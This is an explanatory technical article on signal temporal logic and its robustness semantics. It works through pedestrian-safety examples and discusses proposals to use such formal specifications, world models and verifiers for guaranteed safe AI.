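# Quantitative temporal logics as a language for AI harm constraints

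## What are quantitative temporal logics, and why propose them for constraining AI?

Quantitative temporal logics are formal languages for writing rules about how a system may behave over time. A computer can compare a record or prediction of the system's behavior with such a rule and calculate a single number, which is positive if the system keeps the rule, negative if it breaks it, and further from zero the wider the margin. The best-known of these languages is signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004 to check simulations of circuits and control systems. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes STL as widely adopted for safety conditions and response times in cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and aircraft in which software controls a physical process. Some AI safety researchers now want to constrain AI systems with formal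 rules of this general kind, and to check the rules against a model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions.

### One rule, written three ways

A familiar driving rule is to keep at least 2 metres from pedestrians and to slow down in time when one is near. Let d be the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres and v the car's speed in metres per second. For illustration, suppose "near" means under 20 metres, "slow" means at most 3 metres per second, and "in time" means within 2 seconds.

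A programmer could give this rule to a computer as a list of forbidden states, where a state describes the car and its surroundings at one moment. Forbidding every state with d below 2 expresses the first half of the rule exactly. The second half can't be expressed this way, because whether 8 metres per second is acceptable at a distance of 12 metres depends on how long the pedestrian has been near, which the state doesn't include. If the list forbade being near and fast at once, any car at ordinary speed would be in a forbidden state the instant a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, before the brakes could act. The programmer can add a timer to the state, but then every rule with a deadline needs its own timer.

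Designers usually train a learning system with a reward score: they assign points to each step, and the system learns to collect a high total. Say the car gains 1 point per metre of progress and loses 100 for each tenth of a second spent within 2 metres of a pedestrian. Unlike the list, this score reflects that progress matters and that a long intrusion is worse than a short one. But it also lets progress make up for an intrusion. A car that gains 150 metres by spending a tenth of a second too close to someone finishes 50 points ahead of a car that waited. A bigger penalty only changes how much progress is needed to outweigh the intrusion. Enforcing the deadline would also still require a timer.

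Here is the same rule as a temporal formula:

*always (d ≥ 2) and always (if d < 20, then eventually within 2 seconds (v ≤ 3))*

The deadline is now part of the rule, and no amount of progress makes up for a violation. But the formula doesn't require the car to drive, so a parked car with nobody nearby satisfies it.

### Trajectories, predicates and operators

The object that a formula judges is a trajectory, the sequence of states that a system and its surroundings pass through over time. In STL a trajectory consists of signals, quantities such as d and v that take a real-number value at every moment. A predicate is a basic condition on the state at one moment. STL writes it as a function that must not fall below zero, so that "at least 2 metres away" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. The ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if–then) combine predicates, and three temporal operators reach beyond the present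 moment:

- *always[a,b] φ* holds at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- *eventually[a,b] φ* holds at time t if φ holds at one moment or more in that window.
- *φ until[a,b] ψ* holds at time t if ψ holds at some moment in that window and φ holds continuously up to then.

"Until" is the basic temporal operator. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time zero.

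The operators can be nested, and most of the interesting rules require this. The pedestrian formula above allows a car to slow to 3 metres per second for an instant and then accelerate past the pedestrian. Replacing the last part with "eventually within 2 seconds ((v ≤ 3) until (d ≥ 20))" prevents this by requiring the car to stay slow until the pedestrian is no longer near. But "until", as defined above, requires its second condition to become true at some point, so a car breaks the rule if it stops for a pedestrian who then stands at the kerb until the recording ends.

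*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), notes that definitions differ on this point. A weaker "until" drops the requirement, so the car passes. The survey also sets a convention for recordings that stop early. "Eventually" fails if the awaited event hasn't occurred by the end, while "always" passes if nothing has gone wrong so far, so whether a car passes can depend on when the recording was stopped.

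### From programs to signals

These operators are older than STL. Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into computer science in 1977 as a way to reason about programs, including those that run side by side and never finish. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler identify three features of the framework that grew from it: time is a sequence of steps with no measure of how far apart they are, states are discrete, and a formula is either satisfied or not. Researchers later extended the framework largely by dropping these features one at a time.

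*Signal Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides by Nenzi (2019), uses rules for a robot as examples. LTL can require that whenever the robot visits the kitchen, it visits the bedroom afterwards, but because LTL does not measure time, a robot that gets there a year later still complies. LTL's "next" operator can be used to count steps, but the formulas soon grow unwieldy, and continuous time has no next moment. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans published in 1990, attaches time intervals to the operators, so the bedroom visit can have a deadline of 15 minutes.

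MTL works with propositions that are either true or false, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", while STL puts conditions on measured quantities. In Nenzi's STL version of the rules, a room is a rectangle of floor coordinates, and the formula compares the robot's position with its edges. In an example from STL's original use, Maler and Ničković describe a circuit whose signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger fires, its absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The second requirement is written "always (if the trigger rises, then eventually[0,600] always[0,300] (|x| < 1))". Many safety rules, including the pedestrian rule, also require a condition to be met within a set time after an event and then to last.

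These logics still gave only a yes-or-no answer. Engineers disliked this because physical quantities are noisy and models of physical systems are approximate. If the limit is c, a value just above c gets the same "no" as one far above it, and a narrow pass gets the same "yes" as a comfortable one. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals under the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both satisfy the rule, but one does so by such a small margin that a little bounded noise could make it fail. Fainekos and Pappas therefore gave each signal a number, its robustness, which measures how large a disturbance the signal can absorb before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler saw that such a number can also guide a search, since it shows whether a change to the system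 brings it closer to satisfying the rule or further away.

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a trajectory. It does the timekeeping that the forbidden-state list would have needed, deriving each timer from the formula so that nobody has to build it by hand. Maler, in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, stresses that monitoring doesn't require a proper mathematical model of the system. It works on trajectories from any black box and on recordings of a real machine. STL is a candidate for constraining AI only because monitoring has this property. A neural network's prediction of what will happen next is also a trajectory, so a monitor can evaluate it if it contains the quantities named in the formula, although the monitor can't tell whether the prediction is accurate.

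### The proposal for AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from a complaint about testing. Testers can search a model for dangerous behaviour and miss it. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, they note, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that highly capable AI systems need quantitative guarantees of the kind that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. It proposes to build them from three parts:

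- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which establishes that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The verifier may produce a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation continues. In the car example, the AI proposes a plan for steering and braking, the world model predicts where the car and pedestrian will go, and the verifier shows that the predicted trajectories satisfy the formula, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

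Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check the relation between an AI's inputs and its outputs. That is enough for some useful rules, such as "Send the brake command within 0.2 seconds of the sensor reporting a pedestrian", because a log of the controller's inputs and outputs shows whether it obeyed. "Stay 2 metres away" is a rule about an outcome, which also depends on the road and the pedestrian, so the same brake command can satisfy it on dry asphalt and break it on ice. A recording can show whether the car kept its distance, but by then the pedestrian may already have been hurt. Checking the rule before the car acts requires a model that predicts the outcome. The same distinction applies to the paper's biological examples. A DNA synthesiser needs little knowledge of the world to refuse a fixed list of sequences, but keeping the risk of harm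 from any newly designed sequence below a bound requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

The paper also distinguishes specifications from reward functions, which much of the AI safety literature uses to formalise good behaviour. The two differ partly in what they can express. Specifications may use probabilistic temporal logics, questions about what would have happened otherwise, and conditions that compare several trajectories, and the authors hold that reward functions typically cannot express these. A reward function can still reward meeting a deadline if a programmer adds a timer to the state. But if the reward for progress has no upper limit, enough progress can outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking a rule.

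A specification also differs in that it can be fully satisfied. Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as a special case of specifications but exclude unbounded ones, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely and so remove the pressure to optimise further. A car that has kept 2 metres from people has met its specification, whereas an open-ended score would keep rewarding more distance. STL's robustness number fits poorly with this requirement, since for "d ≥ 2" it keeps growing as the car moves away from people. The specification can be fully satisfied only if designers treat any positive value as good enough.

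The temporal logic the paper names is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express the requirement that a condition hold with at least a given probability. For automated vehicles, the paper suggests a "rulebook", an ordered set of rules that includes temporal formulas, cost functions and probability bounds. It stops short of endorsing signal temporal logic (STL), but the framework leaves the choice of logic open, and STL is one candidate. STL handles measured quantities and deadlines directly, and engineers already have tools for it.

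The version of the scheme that is easiest to build today ranks fairly low on the paper's own scales. Hand-written rules for limited safety properties are at level 3 of 7 for specifications, and a trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5 for world models. An automated search for inputs that cause failures is at level 4 or 5 of 10 for verifiers, while the paper calls for level 8 or above for a strong guarantee.

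Maler was sceptical about classical verification even for much less ambitious systems than these. He wrote that it assumes a very faithful model, requirements that accurately separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough to analyse. He thought the first two conditions hold for some hardware and software components but for very little that involves physics, though he added that airplanes still fly most of the time.

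STL or a relative of it must meet four conditions to serve as a language for constraints on AI harm. First, it must be able to express the harm. Distance and speed are easy to express, but "harmful advice" is vague even in English. Second, people must be able to write the formula correctly, and the example of the kerbside pedestrian suggests how easily they can get it wrong. Third, the formula must be checkable. Checking a single trajectory takes little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the trajectory's length. But Bartocci and colleagues note that proving an STL formula for a whole system is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Fourth, the formula must keep its meaning outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that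 covers n steps in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

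## How is the robustness number computed, and what does it guarantee?

Fainekos and Pappas first define robustness as a distance. The gap between two trajectories is the largest difference between them at any moment, and the robustness of a trajectory that satisfies a formula is its gap to the nearest trajectory that violates it. For a trajectory that violates the formula, robustness is minus the gap to the nearest one that satisfies it. Computing this directly would require a description of the set of all trajectories that satisfy the formula, which generally can't be written down for continuous-time signals. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) also sets the true distance aside as hard to evaluate.

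Fainekos and Pappas therefore also gave rules for MTL that use the parts of the formula to estimate the distance. Donzé and Maler restated these rules for STL in 2010. In practice, "robustness" nearly always means the result of these rules. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes them as the most common choice in testing and monitoring. *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, by Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, lists many variants based on sums, averages or smooth approximations.

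### The rules

Every STL formula has one of four forms:

*φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and ψ | φ until[a,b] ψ*

Here x is the state, f(x) ≥ 0 is a predicate, and φ and ψ are formulas. All other operators are shorthand. "φ or ψ" means "not (not φ and not ψ)", and "if φ then ψ" means "(not φ) or ψ".

Donzé and Maler get from true-or-false verdicts to numbers with one small change. Suppose true is +1 and false is −1. Then "not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of two values, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" is a long "and" over all the moments in its window, and "eventually" is a long "or". If we keep these operations but give each predicate the value f(x) instead of +1 or −1, we get robustness. With ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, the rules are:

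- ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(always[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(eventually[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same window
- ρ(φ until[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over all t′ in that window, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) from t up to t′)

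The last rule gives a score to each moment t′ at which ψ could end the wait. That score is the lower of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score before t′. The score of the whole formula is the highest of these.

### A worked example

A car approaches a pedestrian, and a recorder stores the distance d and the speed v once a second for five seconds. Rule A requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian. Rule B applies at seconds 0 to 3 and requires that if the car is nearer than 10 metres, its speed drops below 5 metres per second within 2 seconds. Rule B stops at second 3 because the deadline for that second falls at the end of the recording.

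| Second | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 2 | d − 10 | 5 − v | Highest 5 − v within 2 s | Rule B at this second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −5 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.7 | 2 | −6 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | −7.5 | 1 | | |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −7 | 1 | | |

Rule A is an "always", so its score is the lowest value of d − 2, which is 0.5 at second 4.

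The innermost part of rule B is the predicate "speed below 5", which has the value 5 − v. "Eventually within 2 seconds" takes the highest of these values over the current second and the next two. The "if" means "either the car is at least 10 metres away, or it slows in time", so it takes the higher of d − 10 and the "eventually" value. At second 0 the car doesn't slow in time (−1), but it is still 12 metres away, so the score is 2. At second 1 the car is nearer than 10 metres, and the best speed value up to second 3 is 0.3, so the score is 0.3. The outer "always" takes the lowest entry in the last column, so rule B scores 0.3. Both rules together score min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3.

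The same data can be used to score an "until" rule, such as "stay at least 2 metres away until the speed is below 5". Each second that could end the wait gets a score, which is the smaller of the speed margin at that second and the smallest distance margin before it. Second 3 scores min(0.3, 4) = 0.3, second 4 scores min(1, 2) = 1, and second 5 scores min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. Earlier seconds have negative scores. The rule's score is the highest of these, which is 1. Definitions differ on whether the distance condition must also hold at the second that ends the wait. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) requires this, which lowers the score to 0.5.

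### What the sign guarantees

The first theorem about robustness is soundness, which means that the number's sign matches the yes-or-no verdict unless the number is zero. The proof starts with the predicates, where the claim is obvious, and works up to larger formulas. Each rule for combining numbers matches its logical counterpart. For example, the minimum of two numbers is positive exactly when both are positive, just as "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are true. Chevallier and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to check a proof of soundness for a smooth version of the rules, which they built for training neural networks.

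The soundness guarantee doesn't cover a score of zero. A car exactly 2 metres away satisfies "d ≥ 2" and violates "d > 2", but it scores 0 on both because its distance to the boundary is the same whether or not the formula includes the boundary. It is safer to treat zero as inconclusive than to count it as satisfied, as some definitions do, because when a formula scores 0, so does its negation, and the two can't both be true.

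### How much disturbance a verdict survives

The second theorem guarantees that if a trajectory has robustness r, a disturbance smaller than |r| at every moment can't change the verdict.

If every predicate's value changes by at most δ, the robustness of the whole formula also changes by at most δ, because none of the rules for computing it can amplify a change. Flipping a number's sign doesn't affect how much it changes, and if two numbers each change by at most δ, so do their minimum and maximum. So when δ is less than |r|, where r is the original robustness, the robustness can't cross zero. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses the inequalities for the minimum and maximum to extend this result to random processes.

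Donzé and Maler state the theorem in this form, for disturbances to the values of the predicates. Engineers usually want to know about disturbances to the state itself, such as an error in a measured position. A guarantee against these requires the predicates to be Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a constant L such that changing the state by some amount changes each predicate's value by at most L times that amount. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the robustness then has the same property, so no disturbance to the state smaller than |r|/L can change the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas satisfy the condition by defining a predicate's value as the distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the predicate is true, which makes L equal to 1.

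The condition matters because the same predicate can be written in many ways. Rewriting "d − 2 ≥ 0" as "10d − 20 ≥ 0" doesn't change when it is true, but it raises rule A's score from 0.5 to 5. L is now 10, so the car can still tolerate only half a metre of error. Other predicates have no constant L at all. Suppose a rule requires at least 2 seconds to collision, calculated as distance divided by speed. A car 3 metres from a pedestrian and moving forward at 0.1 metres per second has 30 seconds, so it scores 28. Going 1.5 metres per second faster would break the rule.

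In the worked example both predicates have L = 1, so errors below 0.3 metres in distance and below 0.3 metres per second in speed can't change whether both rules hold. Robustness could therefore let us infer from a prediction with bounded error whether the real trajectory obeys the rules. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, treat the trajectory from a simulator or mathematical model as the nominal one and the real trajectory as a disturbed version of it. If the table above were a world model's forecast, and its errors in both quantities were always below 0.3, the real car would obey both rules at the seconds listed.

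The number can understate the true margin. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, a robot standing at 0 must always be in at least one of two overlapping corridors, one running from −1 to 2 metres and the other from −2 to 1. It would have to move 2 metres to leave both, but it is only 1 metre from the nearest edge of each, so the rules give max(1, 1) = 1. The rules can even give zero for a formula that no trajectory could violate. For example, a robot at 0 scores 0 on "position at least 0 or at most 0". The estimate is conservative because it never exceeds the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas show that it equals the true margin for a satisfied formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", provided each predicate's value is the distance to its edge, so Rule A's half metre is exact.

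Sampling is a more serious gap, because the samples can satisfy a rule that the continuous motion violates. Chevallier and colleagues note that the choice of sampling times can make a formula true or false for the same underlying motion. The car could have been 1 metre from the pedestrian at some moment between seconds 4 and 5 without the table showing it. Fainekos and Pappas close the gap by assuming a limit on how far the signal can move between samples. If the robustness of the samples exceeds that limit, and the samples are dense enough for the formula's time windows, the continuous motion satisfies the formula too. If the distance could change by up to 10 metres per second, rule A's margin of 0.5 metres would be enough only with samples less than a twentieth of a second apart. Worse still, a rule about what must always hold between seconds 1 and 2 passes automatically if no sample falls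 in that interval.

### Margins in time

The disturbances considered so far change a signal's values, not its timing. Donzé and Maler point out that three signals with the same peak in a window get the same score for "eventually (x > 0)", even if one is positive for most of the window, another has only a brief spike, and the third almost misses the deadline. They therefore define a second measure, time robustness. For a predicate at a given moment, it is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value, or how long it will keep it, with a plus sign for true and a minus sign for false. The same minimum and maximum rules then combine these durations through the formula. The result bounds how much later or earlier predicates can switch between true and false without changing the verdict.

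In the pedestrian example, the car satisfies rule B with no time to spare, which the score of 0.3 does not reflect. The car is near at second 1, so it must be slow by second 3, and it first becomes slow at second 3. It would have broken the rule if the brakes had responded one second later while the distances stayed the same, but not if the distances and speeds had both shifted one second later. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) analyses these two cases as asynchronous and synchronous temporal robustness, respectively.

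Even with separate margins for values and timing, a trajectory can fail when both kinds of error occur together, each within its own margin. Suppose a car must drop below 5 metres per second at some point in the next 10 seconds, and its speed falls steadily from 12 to 2 over that time. It can tolerate an error of almost 3 metres per second or a delay of almost 3 seconds. But with an error of 2 and a delay of 2 together, its speed at the deadline is 6, and it fails. Schön and Lindemann therefore compute the whole set of combinations of value and timing errors that a trajectory can tolerate. Donzé and Maler had already sketched such a trade-off by calculating the time margin that remains after reserving a chosen value margin.

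### Units, and what the number doesn't measure

Rule A's score is in metres and rule B's is in metres per second, but "and" takes the smaller number regardless of units. If the recorder had stored speed in kilometres per hour, the limit of 5 would be 18, the speed at second 3 would be 16.92, and rule B would score 1.08. The pair would then score min(0.5, 1.08) = 0.5. The car's behaviour would be the same, but rule A would now determine the score, and the critical moment would move from second 1 to second 4. A designer who used the score to decide what to fix would work on the braking if speed were in metres per second, and on the clearance if it were in kilometres per hour.

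The choice of units never affects the sign, and both versions of the guarantee are true. With speed in metres per second, the verdict holds for errors below 0.3 metres and 0.3 metres per second. With speed in kilometres per hour, it holds for errors below 0.5 metres and 0.5 kilometres per hour, which is about 0.14 metres per second. The verdict would also hold for simultaneous errors of just under 0.5 metres and 0.3 metres per second, which a single number can't express. When the parts of a rule have different units, it's better to report their scores separately.

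*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) acknowledges that the robustness of a formula with mixed units has no direct physical interpretation in its own logic, and traces this problem to the standard rules for STL. The scales can differ greatly. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a condition on a car's speed scores 45 while a condition on its engine revolutions scores −1,700. The usual remedy, which tools that search for violations also use, is to divide each quantity by its expected range. This makes explicit how many metres of clearance are worth one metre per second of speed, but someone still has to choose that rate. With a range of 50 metres for distance and 15 metres per second for speed, rule A scores 0.01 and rule B scores 0.02, so rule A determines the robustness. If the range for distance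 is 10 metres instead, rule A scores 0.05 and rule B determines the robustness.

Scores aren't comparable across formulas even when the units match. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) considers the predicates "x ≥ 10" and "x ≥ 10,000,000" on trajectories whose values typically lie between −3 and 3. Both predicates are false on essentially all of these trajectories, but the first scores around −10 and the second around −10 million.

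Robustness is also not a probability. Donzé and Maler note that a probability of satisfaction belongs to a set of possible behaviours, while each behaviour either satisfies the formula or doesn't. A speed margin of 0.3 metres per second is ample if the speedometer is accurate to 0.01 metres per second, but gives little assurance if it is accurate only to 1. Converting a margin into a probability requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which the formula doesn't specify.

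A negative score measures how far the car fell short of the rule's threshold, not how bad the harm was. Rule A gives −0.5 to a car that passes 1.5 metres from someone, whether it is moving at walking pace or at 100 kilometres per hour. Because "always" depends only on the worst moment, a tenth of a second at 1.5 metres scores the same as a full minute. A collision scores −2, whether the pedestrian is bruised or killed. A designer can write severity into the predicates, for example by making the required distance grow with speed, but the measure of harm then comes from the designer rather than from the logic.

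### Computing cost

The computation for one trajectory grows in proportion to the size of the formula, because a program handles each operator once, starting with the predicates. For "and", it is also proportional to the number of samples. "Until" is harder to bound. Donzé and Maler conjecture that its computation grows with the number of samples multiplied by the number that fit in the time window, and in their tests it usually needed less than that.

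"Always" and "eventually" take little computation even with long windows. To track the lowest value in a moving window, a program keeps a short list of candidates and deletes a value as soon as a lower one arrives, because the older value will leave the window first and can never be the minimum again. This saves rescanning the window at every step. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) use this method in *MSTLO*, a software library for monitoring, and measure its speed on a laptop. For the rule "for 1,000 seconds, whenever x exceeds 0.5, it falls below 0 within 100 seconds", with one sample per second, computing the robustness took about 0.3 microseconds per sample. An "until" with a window of 1,000 seconds took 4.4 microseconds per sample.

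These times assume simple predicates. In Fainekos and Pappas's version, a predicate's value is the distance to the edge of a region. Computing this distance takes one subtraction for a speed limit, a short formula for a flat boundary in many dimensions, and a numerical optimisation for a general convex shape. If the predicate is the output of a large neural network, running the network will take far longer than evaluating the logic.

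### Verdicts on unfinished trajectories

All the rules so far assume a complete trajectory. A monitor on a moving car has only the part up to now, and the simplest solution is to wait for the rest. In Thomsen and colleagues' test case, an incubator, the rule covers the next 30 seconds and allows the temperature up to 360 seconds to recover after a drop, so waiting for complete data delays the verdict by 390 seconds.

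Many verdicts are certain before the trajectory ends. An "always" formula fails at the first violation, whatever happens next, and some monitors report this at once. Until a verdict is certain, a monitor can return a third answer, "unknown", as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single number with an interval that contains every robustness value the finished trajectory could still have. The monitor replaces each value it hasn't yet received with a range, from the lowest possible value to the highest, and applies the usual rules to both ends. The trajectory is certain to satisfy the formula if the whole interval is above zero, and certain to violate it if the whole interval is below zero.

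Suppose the distance to the pedestrian can be anything from 0 to 50 metres and the speed anything from 0 to 15 metres per second. After second 2, rule A's interval runs from −2 to 4, because the car might still hit the pedestrian and the score can no longer rise above 4. Rule B's interval runs from −10 to 2. At second 3 the speed reaches 4.7, and rule B's interval shrinks to the single value 0.3, because the deadline from second 1 has passed with a margin of 0.3 and no later deadline can have a smaller one. This settles rule B two seconds before the recording ends, whereas rule A has to wait, because a rule of the form "always keep your distance" can fail early but can pass only at the end.

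Deshmukh and colleagues used the intervals to stop simulations as soon as the verdict was certain. Each simulation typically took several hours, and in most experiments early stopping saved 10 to 20 per cent of that time, while computing the intervals added less than 1 per cent. The extra computing time can matter more on a live system. In Thomsen and colleagues' measurements, the interval version of the 1,000-second rule took 469 microseconds per sample, over a thousand times longer than computing the plain number, and the "until" rule took 2.7 milliseconds. Their tool requires every window to have an end. With an endless "always", a monitor that waits for complete data never reaches a verdict, and for many formulas the interval never becomes narrow enough to be useful.

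These intervals are wide because they allow for every possible future, including ones in which the car jumps forward 40 metres in a second. A predictor, such as a world model, can fill in the missing part with a likely continuation and return a single number immediately. Deshmukh and colleagues mention an earlier monitor that worked this way, but caution that its number can't in general be formally trusted while the data are incomplete.

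## Which harms can a formula about a single trajectory describe?

The rules in the previous section give a number for any STL formula, but someone first has to write the harm as a formula. They may be unable to do so because the logic cannot express the required pattern over time, or because nobody knows how to measure the condition that makes an outcome harmful.

### Patterns that plain STL can state

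The simplest safety rule is never to enter a dangerous state, such as being within 2 metres of a pedestrian:

*always (d ≥ 2)*

The same form works for the maximum pressure in a boiler or the minimum oxygen level in a patient's blood. It would also work for "never give harmful advice", which needs only the temporal operator "always". But no one has the predicate this requires, a function of a text that is negative exactly when the advice is harmful.

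Other rules require a response to a hazard within a deadline:

*always (if gas ≥ 50, then eventually within 10 seconds (valve ≤ 0))*

Signal temporal logic (STL) is well suited to rules such as "whenever the gas concentration reaches 50 parts per million, the valve closes within 10 seconds." The concentration and the delay are both easy to measure. But if a faulty sensor's reading never reaches 50, the formula is true however much gas escapes, because its condition is never met.

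A rule about safe order uses "until":

*(flow ≤ 0) until (confirmed ≥ 1)*

An infusion pump must deliver nothing until a nurse has confirmed the dose. A pump that nobody ever uses breaks this rule, because the standard "until" operator requires the confirmation to happen eventually. The designer can fix this by adding "or always (flow ≤ 0)". The formula also places no limits on the pump after the first confirmation, so it needs a trigger such as "whenever a new prescription arrives" to cover later doses.

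Some breaches are tolerable if they are short. A car may have to leave its lane briefly when another vehicle crowds it, and "always in lane" would count that as a failure. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a pattern for recovery. With a limit of 3 seconds outside the lane and a requirement to stay inside for 10 seconds afterwards, it becomes:

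*(outside lane) until[0,3] always[0,10] (inside lane)*

Simpler formulas are too permissive. "If outside, then eventually inside" allows the car to swerve out again as soon as it returns. "Eventually[0,3] always[0,10] (inside lane)" allows it to return, leave and return again, provided it begins a 10-second stay in the lane within 3 seconds, whereas the recovery pattern requires the first return to last.

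To cover every departure, the designer has to wrap the pattern in "always (if outside lane, then …)". Chen and colleagues suggest that putting "always" alone in front of the pattern is enough, but by their own definition this is too strict. One second before any departure, the car is inside the lane but won't stay there for 10 seconds, so the pattern fails at that moment, however quickly the car recovers.

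The score for the pattern is a pair of times. A car that returns to its lane after 1 second and then stays there for 14 seconds scores (2, 4), because it returned 2 seconds early and stayed 4 seconds longer than required. When neither of two pairs is better in both respects, such as (2, 5) and (3, 3), the method keeps both instead of deciding how much one time should count against the other. The pair doesn't show how far the car strayed from its lane.

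### Harm that builds up

Some harms depend on total exposure. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* gives safety limits of this kind for an artificial pancreas, which is an insulin pump controlled by a glucose sensor and used by people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should be below 70 milligrams per decilitre for less than 4 per cent of the day, above 180 for less than 25 per cent, and between the two for at least 70 per cent.

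None of the patterns above fits these limits. "Always (x ≤ 180)" fails at the first high reading after a meal, while a rule that allows three hours for each recovery accepts any number of shorter spells. The extension therefore adds an operator, C, which holds if a condition is true for at least a given total time within a window. The limit on high glucose becomes:

*not C[0 h, 24 h; 6 h] (x > 180)*

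The constraint requires glucose to be above 180 for less than six hours in total over the day. In one simulated day, it exceeds 180 in three spells of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Each spell would pass the three-hour rule, but together they last 380 minutes, over the limit of 360. The monitor reports the violation at about 20:55, before the day ends.

The robustness of C comes from ranking the moments in the window by their margins. Suppose at least three of five readings must be in range, and their margins are 30, 20, 12, 5 and −10. The robustness is the third-largest margin, 12, because an error smaller than 12 leaves at least three readings in range. Robustness is in units of glucose, so it doesn't measure how many minutes remain before the limit.

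Plain STL can express a cumulative limit on sampled signals, the only kind the paper considers, although the paper argues that no plain STL formula can. "At least two of three readings" can be written as "(first and second) or (first and third) or (second and third)", and the ordinary minimum and maximum rules then give the same score as C. But the pancreas has 288 readings a day, and listing every way for 70 per cent of them to be in range would take about 10⁷⁵ combinations. In practice, an engineer needs either the new operator or a running total added to the state. With a signal for "minutes above 180 in the past day", the rule is "always (total ≤ 360)", and its robustness is in minutes. The engineer then has to build each total by hand, like the timers that the list of forbidden states needed.

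A limit on total time also doesn't account for severity, since 350 minutes at 181 and 350 minutes at 400 both pass. A standard for electricity grids, which the paper also formalises, handles this with several limits. In any one minute, the voltage may exceed 1.3 times its normal peak for 16 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds and 1.7 times for 1.6 milliseconds, and it may never exceed twice the normal peak. The same approach could work for any harm with a measurable intensity, such as noise or radiation. The logic could also add up time spent in distress or loss of trust, but nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

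### Many people at once

An STL formula refers to a fixed list of signals. The pedestrian rule covers a crowd only because d is the distance to the *nearest* pedestrian, which another program has to compute. So the score is the same whether one person or twenty are standing 1 metre from the car.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, extend the logic to groups of agents, which may be robots, people or places. Links between the agents form graphs, and each link can carry a number such as a distance. The operators "In" and "Out" count an agent's incoming or outgoing links that have a number in a given range and connect it to an agent satisfying a given condition. "For all" and "exists" then apply a formula to every agent in a set, or to at least one. A rule for a fleet of n drones is:

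*always[0,2 min] for all drones (Out[distance ≥ 0.3 miles; count = n − 1] true)*

Consider the rule that every drone in a fleet must stay at least 0.3 miles from every other drone for the next two minutes. In simulations over 81 time windows, a fleet of 4 drones satisfied the rule in 76 windows, a fleet of 10 in 64, and a fleet of 50 in none.

Counting also lets a formula require alternatives. For a bike-sharing station in Jersey City, Zhao and colleagues wrote a rule that whenever fewer than 5 bikes remain, there must be at least 5 ways to reach a station with 8 or more bikes within 8 minutes. The station satisfied the rule on all 31 days of October 2024. But walking and public transport to the same station count as separate ways, so three well-stocked stations could be enough.

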